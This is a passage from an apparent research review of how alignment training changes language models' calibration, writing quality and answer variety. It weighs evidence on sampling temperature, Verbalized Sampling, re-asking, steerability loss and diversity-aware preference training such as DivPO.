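In one of OpenAI's own examples, two models were asked about the biggest baseball signing of the 2025–26 offseason. The older GPT-5.2 Instant named Juan Soto, whose contract dated from the previous year, without any hint of doubt. GPT-5.3 Instant named Kyle Tucker, which OpenAI treats as correct, and introduced him as "the clear answer". A reader could not have told which answer was correct from how sure they sounded. The update also removed caveats that OpenAI considered unnecessary. Most seem to have been safety warnings, and removing those does not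 harm calibration, but any that expressed real doubt would have been useful.

OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026), lists a hallucination rate of 4.2%, down from 12.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also says there that Astra is three times less likely to misdescribe its own capabilities. Because the hallucination rate fell by the same factor, both claims probably refer to the same test. If so, the 4.2% measures false claims about what the model can do and has little to do with facts about the world. The page's results tables don't compare confidence with accuracy. For commercial models of this generation, the best direct evidence on calibration is still the test by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, in which GPT-5.2 was better calibrated about an answer when it appeared to come from the user.

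Forecasting contests, such as those the platform Metaculus runs for AI bots and people, are a more demanding test because forecasters must give probabilities and lose points for misplaced confidence. A bot can do well only if the aligned model behind it still has much of the information needed to estimate probabilities well.

But a forecasting bot is a system built around a model. Its builder can have the model search the news, ask it the same question many times and average the answers. Suppose five runs give 99%, 95%, 90%, 60% and 56%. The average is 80%, a reasonable forecast if such events happen four times in five, but a user who asked once might have seen 99%. A builder can also check past forecasts and correct a habit of overconfidence. Scores depend on knowledge as well as calibration, so a bot can also improve through better information and reasoning. A high score would suggest that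 developers can work around the loss of calibration, but it would be much weaker evidence that users should believe an assistant that claims to be 95% sure.

### Whether newer assistants write better

At a public meeting in January 2026, a developer asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about complaints that GPT-5.2's writing was "unwieldy" and "hard to read" compared with that of GPT-4.5, a model from February 2025. Altman replied, "I think we just screwed that up," according to both Search Engine Journal's *Sam Altman Says OpenAI “Screwed Up” GPT-5.2 Writing Quality* and TechRadar's *Sam Altman admits OpenAI ‘screwed up’ the writing quality on ChatGPT 5.2*. He explained that OpenAI had limited capacity and had put most of its effort into reasoning and coding, and said he hoped later versions would write much better than GPT-4.5.

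The concession confirms that a more capable model can write worse than its predecessor. The decline may not be entirely an alignment tax, because the two models may not share a base model. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.5, its first fully retrained base model since GPT-4.5* implies that GPT-5.2 came from an older base model or a modified one. Differences in pretraining or size could then explain part of the decline. In addition, the complaints were about clarity, not a narrow range of styles. Altman's explanation that writing got worse because the company worked on other things does fit the evidence from open models that the choice of training recipe matters a great deal.

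OpenAI presented GPT-5.3 Instant, released that March, as a stronger writing partner "with more range and texture". As evidence, it printed two poems about a Philadelphia mailman's last day, one by GPT-5.2 Instant and one by the new model. The second is better because it uses concrete details, such as a stoop with a chipped blue rail and postcards of beaches the mailman never saw, while the first spells out the tenderness it is meant to evoke.

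Yet the two poems are much alike. In both, the street or its rowhouses lean in, the stoops are familiar, somebody waves, and the mailman's load is light. Both begin their last scene with "At the final" and then turn to the mailman's hands. The prompt accounts for some of this, as Schaeffer and colleagues would point out, since a poem about Philadelphia is likely to contain rowhouses. One pair of poems chosen by the seller proves little, but it does show how a model can improve in quality without any obvious gain in variety.

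Later announcements focus less on literary writing. On the launch page for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI promises documents that match a company's templates and a user's own style, but the page's tables include no test of creative writing. Sudowrite (2026), which sells a fiction-writing tool, found in early tests that Astra "sounds a bit more human than prior GPTs" and added that the company still had much to learn about the model's long fiction. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, from November, again emphasizes professional work. Southern (2026), in *OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra*, reports that the new model writes more concisely by default, which may address the complaint about unwieldy prose.

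Altman conceded at the November launch that OpenAI still had work to do to make the models "nice to work with". In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes that remark and describes reactions to GPT-6.2 Astra as mostly negative, but the main complaint is that the model misjudges what users want. None of these statements includes a blind comparison with GPT-4.5, so they don't show whether OpenAI has kept Altman's promise.

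*Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* lists creative-writing scores for some other models. The scores come from Arena, where users choose between answers from two unnamed models, and from EQ-Bench, where a language model is the judge. The "mini" and "nano" versions are cheaper and presumably smaller.

| Model | Arena, full / mini / nano | EQ-Bench, full / mini / nano |
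|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 1402 / 1349 / 1306 | 1419 / 1231 / 1034 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1429 / 1417 / 1336 | 2019 / 1726 / no score |

Users and the language model judge both rate the newer generation higher, and the larger model higher within each generation, but the sizes of the differences vary. Users rate GPT-5.4 27 points above GPT-4.1, which is half the gap between GPT-4.1 and its mini version. The language model rates it 600 points higher, more than three times the corresponding gap in its own ratings. Evaluations that rely on a language model's ratings may therefore greatly overstate how much better new models seem to readers. Developers who train against such a judge also risk making every model write to suit the same preferences.

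Readers may already like AI fiction as much as human fiction, at least in short pieces. In August 2026, researchers at Villanova University published an experiment with 1,682 readers and six stories. People wrote three of the stories, and an AI produced the other three from those originals (新京报, *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎*, 2026). Darth Sahara (2026) reports in *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* that readers found the AI versions better and more engaging, especially when they believed a person had written them. Readers also couldn't reliably tell which stories were AI-generated (dpa, *People cannot tell whether short stories are generated by AI*, 2026).

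This is a good result for the quality of single stories, though three pairs are a small sample however many people read them. It doesn't show how well the AI would have done without a human story to start from. Like the judge model that Karouzos and colleagues used, the readers had no way to notice repetition.

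## Whether prompting, sampling or retraining brings the variety back

If a simple instruction restores an aligned model's variety, post-training has only changed the model's default behavior, but if no instruction does, the model may have lost an ability. Dierking and colleagues call these two problems default collapse and steerability loss, and a model can show either without the other. In default collapse, a model's answers to a neutral prompt concentrate on one perspective. In steerability loss, the model no longer takes another perspective when told to.

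If one prompt brings back the missing answers, the model can still produce them. Failed prompts are much weaker evidence that it can't, because a better prompt may exist.

### Changing how the model samples

Temperature is the easiest thing to change. Sui tested its effect on story writing in four aligned models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, using a fifth of the stories from the main experiment. For the *New Yorker* stories, the table shows the gap, defined as the average surprise per token of the authors' sentences minus that of the model's own. The last column gives the base model's gap at a temperature of 1, on the full set of stories.

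| Model | Aligned, 0.6 | Aligned, 1 | Aligned, 1.5 | Base model, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 1.87 | 1.81 | 1.67 | 1.29 |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | 2.00 | 2.02 | 1.81 | 1.40 |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 2.23 | 2.23 | 2.08 | 1.36 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 1.38 | 1.33 | −0.33 | 1.27 |

In OLMo, Qwen and Gemma, raising the temperature from 1 to 1.5 removed only 17% to 34% of the difference between the aligned model and its base model. In Llama, the two models barely differed to begin with. At 1.5, Llama's sentences became more surprising than the human authors', but Sui read them and found them incoherent.

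Raising the temperature can add more nonsense than variety, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model gives its most likely next token a probability of 99.8%, a good alternative 0.1%, and 50,000 nonsensical tokens 0.1% between them. At a temperature of 1.5, the good alternative rises to only 0.7%, while the nonsense rises to 27%, because flattening the probabilities raises those of the rarest tokens by the largest factor. Software can exclude very improbable tokens before sampling, which Sui's tests did not do. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026), a paper on training for variety, lists two such methods, nucleus and min-p sampling, among existing ways to diversify a model's output. In the example, they would remove the nonsense but leave the good alternative at about 1%.

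Sui's other measure, of how much a sentence depends on the preceding story, got worse at a temperature of 1.5. All four models' sentences appeared to depend on the story far more than human authors' sentences did, although one would expect more random sentences to depend on it less. Judging by the scores, the sentences became much less probable on their own but, except in Llama, hardly less probable in context. That is hard to explain, so this part of the test deserves less weight. The broader result fits Ahmed and Elafifi's finding that a higher temperature lowered the quality of a small model's answers to open requests.

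Other ways of varying the samples may do better. *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a test in which Qwen3-8B reasoned in a language picked at random for each answer from about 100 languages. The variety of answers still leveled off as the number of samples grew to 200, but much more slowly than when the model always reasoned in the same language. Ordinary repeated sampling therefore seems to miss answers that the model can still produce.

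### Asking for several answers at once

*Verbalized Sampling* has the model write out its options, so that the choice no longer depends on its token probabilities alone. For a joke about coffee, it could work like this:

1. The prompt asks for five jokes about coffee, each with a probability.
2. The model writes five jokes and gives them, say, 40%, 25%, 15%, 12% and 8%.
3. A program picks one of the five at random, using those probabilities.

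If the model tells the first joke 95% of the time when asked for just one, two users who ask that way will get the same joke at least 90% of the time. If each user's joke is instead picked at random from the list, they will get the same one about 27% of the time.

Typicality bias, the tendency of raters to prefer familiar text, suggests why asking for a list should help. Even the most familiar list of five jokes contains five different ones, whereas the most familiar single joke is always the same. But if the model writes the same list every time, all its users will get the same five jokes.

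*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of the field, puts the gain in creative writing at 1.6 to 2.1 times the variety. The finished Instruct model that Karouzos and colleagues tested kept 34% of its base model's variety, so a gain of that size would raise it to between 54% and 71%. The measures differ, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that such a gain would be large and still fall short of a full recovery.

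The method's benefit may not come from the stated probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared the method with just asking for every answer, using simple questions that have many answers. The table shows the percentage of possible answers each model covered when it could list up to 100.

| Model | Where the instruction appears | Plain list | List with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
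| Llama, 8 billion | User's prompt | 92.4 | 93.8 |
| | System prompt | 83.0 | 89.3 |
| GPT-4o | User's prompt | 92.8 | 87.2 |
| | System prompt | 76.3 | 77.6 |

Adding probabilities helped in three of the four comparisons, but by less than moving a plain request from the system prompt to the user's prompt. The paper concludes that Verbalized Sampling performs about as well as a plain list, if not worse. Both kinds of list still do better than asking for one answer at a time. But factual questions are an easy case, and the probabilities may matter more for stories, where nobody can list all the possible answers.

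Sui also tried Verbalized Sampling on stories, with OLMo 2 and Llama 3.1. The model wrote five continuations with probabilities, a program picked one, and the model then scored it as if it followed the plain story text. The gap in surprise between the human writers' sentences and the models' disappeared. On the *New Yorker* stories, it fell from 1.81 to −0.10 for OLMo and from 1.33 to −0.40 for Llama, which means the models' sentences became slightly more surprising than the human writers'.

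Sui warns against treating this as a fix. The sentences come from a list the model wrote under a different prompt, so they don't show that its own distribution over next sentences has widened. OLMo also failed to produce a usable list in more than two thirds of cases, and Llama in more than a third, so the remaining stories are a selected set. Most of the original gap came from each model's familiarity with its own sentences, and Verbalized Sampling may also remove some of that familiarity simply by changing the prompt between writing and scoring.

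### Asking again

Zhang, Diddee and colleagues tested four simpler approaches in NoveltyBench. They gave 100 prompts to Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro, collected eight answers to each, and compared these with answers from eight of the researchers.

| Approach | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | Send the same prompt again in a new conversation | The starting point |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the prompt each time | Slightly more variety |
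| System prompt | Tell the model to give every user a novel answer | Slightly more variety |
| Asking for a different answer | Keep the earlier answers in the conversation and ask for another | Roughly as varied as the eight people |

With the last approach, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Pro beat the human answers on the utility score, which combines variety and quality. This is strong evidence that large commercial assistants can still produce a wide range of good answers. Telling a model to be original does little because each new conversation starts without its earlier answers, so it may give the same "novel" answer every time.

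But asking again helps only the person who asks. If a thousand people each ask once for a baby name and accept the first suggestion, they don't benefit from the model's ability to give eight more. A random choice from a list does help in that case, and String Seed of Thought would too. *Forty Shades of Blue* describes this prompting method as adding random strings to the process as a source of randomness. The human benchmark is also low, because the eight researchers work or study at the same institution, and Zhang, Diddee and colleagues expect a broader group to be more varied.

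### When an instruction stops working

In all of these tests, the user asks for variety and doesn't care which other answers appear. Asking for one particular view that training has discouraged is a harder test. Dierking and colleagues deliberately created this situation with 2,953 questions about everyday decisions. Each question has two reasonable answers, on opposite sides of one of six cultural values. One asks whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open.

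They took GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4 and fine-tuned a separate copy of each toward each of the twelve sides. They trained on just under half of the questions and tested on the rest, including every question about work or family. They measured three things:

- The default is how often the model picks the trained side when the prompt doesn't mention either.
- Steerability is the share of questions on which the model picks the right answer for each side when told to follow that side.
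- Recognition is the share of questions on which the model can match both answers to descriptions of the two sides.

The table shows the averages for Llama 3.1 after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on one side, and after further training on recognition questions alone.

| Measure | Before | After one-sided SFT | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default, trained side | 50% | 100% | 90% |
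| Steerability | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
| Recognition | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Steerability had already fallen to 27% after 48 training steps. When steering failed, the model usually also failed to recognize the requested answer. Much less often, it could identify the answer but didn't choose it. A small number of recognition updates brought both measures back above 90%, so the model probably still knew the opposing side after the one-sided training, even though the prompts could no longer bring it out. This falls between a changed default and a lost ability, because the repair takes little training but only someone who can retrain the model can make it.

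The loss was much smaller when the models answered in their own words. A judge model rated how closely each answer followed the instruction on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as neutral. Llama's average for instructions to argue against the trained side fell from 6.28 to 5.12, so its answers still leaned the requested way. Some versions that almost never picked the opposing option from a list could still argue for it. Most people use assistants to get written answers, so the fall from 88% to 0.9% overstates what a user would notice.

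Lost recognition may not be the whole explanation. Dierking and colleagues acknowledge that recognition training may have improved steerability directly, because the recognition and steering prompts have similar wording. Steerability also ended at 95%, above the original 88%, which suggests that the extra training taught the model something new as well as restoring what it had lost. In a smaller experiment with political survey questions, steerability fell from 46% to 31% during one-sided training while recognition rose from 13% to 33%, so a loss of recognition can't have caused the fall. Recognition training still raised steerability to 66% in that experiment.

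How hard a developer trains a model strongly affects how steerable it remains. Dierking and colleagues used direct preference optimization (DPO) on GPT-4.1 mini and varied the penalty for drifting from the starting model. The default shifted almost completely to the trained side at every penalty strength they tried, but steerability fell from above 80% with the strongest penalty to below 25% with the weakest.

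Dierking and colleagues say that their setup isn't meant to describe deployed models, whose training combines many aims and values. It also doesn't measure the alignment tax directly, because GPT-4.1 mini, at least, was already a finished assistant when they began. They cite Sorensen and colleagues for a comparison with base models. That work observed that released aligned models were less steerable than their base versions across a broad set of tasks.

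### Training that rewards variety

A developer can also change the training so that the model loses less variety. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) changes which answers DPO learns from. The model writes many answers to a prompt, and a reward model scores them. Standard DPO would pair the best answer with the worst. The paper's method, DivPO, instead pairs the most unusual answer in a high-scoring group with the most common answer in a low-scoring group.

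A width setting determines the size of the groups. If scores run from 0 to 10 and the width is 30%, every answer that scores 7 or more is in the high group. At a width of zero, the method is the same as DPO. A wider group gives the method more unusual answers to choose from, but some of them will be worse.

All training started from the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant. In one test, the models listed five words that could appear in a story with a given title. At a width of 30%, the DivPO model used 74.6% more different words than the DPO model but scored 6.4% lower on quality. For the title "The Eyes of the World", 16 lists from the DPO model contained 31 different words, with "witness" in 11 of the lists. The DivPO model's lists contained 58 different words, none of them in more than five lists, and the average quality score was the same.

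The gain was smaller in full stories. Lanchantin and colleagues gave each model's word lists to the original Llama assistant, which wrote a one-paragraph story from each list. The table shows the number of different words across 16 stories and the score from ArmoRM, a reward model.

| Source of the word lists | Different words | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Llama assistant | 766 | 0.161 |
| DPO | 708 | 0.164 |
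| DivPO, width 10% | 737 | 0.163 |
| DivPO, width 30% | 814 | 0.160 |
| DivPO, width 50% | 921 | 0.153 |

At a width of 30%, the stories have 15% more distinct words than those based on the DPO lists, and their quality is about 2% lower. At 50%, they have 30% more distinct words, and their quality is about 7% lower. That seems a good tradeoff for brainstorming, although different words don't guarantee different plots. ArmoRM also selected the training pairs for this task, so the models may have learned to write what it scores highly, and no people rated the stories.

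DivPO made the biggest difference when the task was to invent a person with a first name, a city of birth and a job, which has no best answer. Lanchantin and colleagues counted the different names, cities and jobs in 10,000 attempts as a share of the valid answers. The average was 24% for the Llama assistant and 1% for GPT-4o. Training the Llama assistant with DPO on fresh answers generated during training lowered its average to 9%, while DivPO trained the same way raised it to 54%. Raising the Llama assistant's temperature instead sharply reduced quality.

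These experiments show that preference training can increase variety instead of reducing it. Lanchantin and colleagues didn't test the Llama base model, however, so the experiments don't show how far DivPO restores the variety that alignment removed.

Dierking and colleagues propose a method that lets the developer choose the mix of views in a model's answers. The usual objective of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model. The method adds a second penalty that grows as the mix of views departs from a target. Suppose two views each have a target of 50%, and the best answers expressing one earn 0.1 less reward than the best answers expressing the other. Under the usual objective, the lower-reward view vanishes as the drift penalty weakens. With the second penalty at a strength of 1/10, if that view starts with a share of at least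 about 27%, it never falls below that level, however weak the drift penalty becomes. In preliminary tests in two settings with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method moved the mix closer to its target while the reward on another value improved.

Newer methods are meant to make variety available on request. *Forty Shades of Blue* proposes training a model with explicit mode tokens, markers that each trigger a different way of answering. *PRISM* (2026) also trains a model to offer several correct kinds of answer through a sampling control. According to the paper, this preserved variety during reinforcement learning on mathematics and code, while variety collapsed in a model that had started from standard SFT. Such a control could suit products that need to answer medical questions predictably but write surprising stories.

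### Does recovery get easier with size?

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* states that more capable models gain more from Verbalized Sampling, because the probabilities they write down are better calibrated. Even if that is true, a bigger gain need not mean a smaller remaining loss. If *V* is variety, the share of the alignment tax that a remedy recovers is

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{V_{\text{with remedy}} - V_{\text{aligned}}}{V_{\text{base}} - V_{\text{aligned}}}$$

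Suppose that in ten tries a small base model gives 6 different answers, its aligned version gives 4, and the aligned version with a better prompt gives 5. For a large model, the corresponding counts are 9, 2 and 4. The better prompt doubles the aligned large model's variety and raises the small one's by only a quarter. But it recovers 29% of the variety the large model lost in alignment, compared with 50% for the small model. The large model is still 5 answers short of its base version, while the small model is 1 short.

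Larger models also have more room to improve. In NoveltyBench, a perfect prompt could multiply the number of different answers by 1.9 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant and by 3.1 for the 405-billion-parameter one. Results also depend on how well a model follows a complicated format, and many of OLMo's lists were unusable. Part of any advantage for capable models may therefore come from following the instruction better rather than from retaining more variety.

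The comparison in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* goes against the claim. Adding probabilities to a list of up to 100 answers raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama's score by 1.4 points in one prompt format and 6.3 in the other, but it lowered GPT-4o's score by 5.7 points in one format and raised it by 1.3 in the other. Since GPT-4o comes from a different family and OpenAI hasn't disclosed its size, the comparison is weak evidence about the effect of size.

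The stories that Springer and colleagues collected from released Llama 3 models are more informative. Asking for several stories in one answer kept the aligned models' variety from falling with size, so this prompt helped larger models more, as the claim would predict. But the base models' variety rose with size, so the gap that remained between the base and aligned models after prompting also grew.

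No such comparison exists for the other remedies. Sui's temperature tests and the steerability experiments used one model from each family, and the DivPO results come from a single 8-billion-parameter model. A larger model might need less retraining to recover its variety because it has more good answers to draw on, or it might need more if it has learned the narrow examples it was trained on more thoroughly. Running DivPO on the 8- and 70-billion-parameter Llama models, with both base models as a reference, would test this directly.
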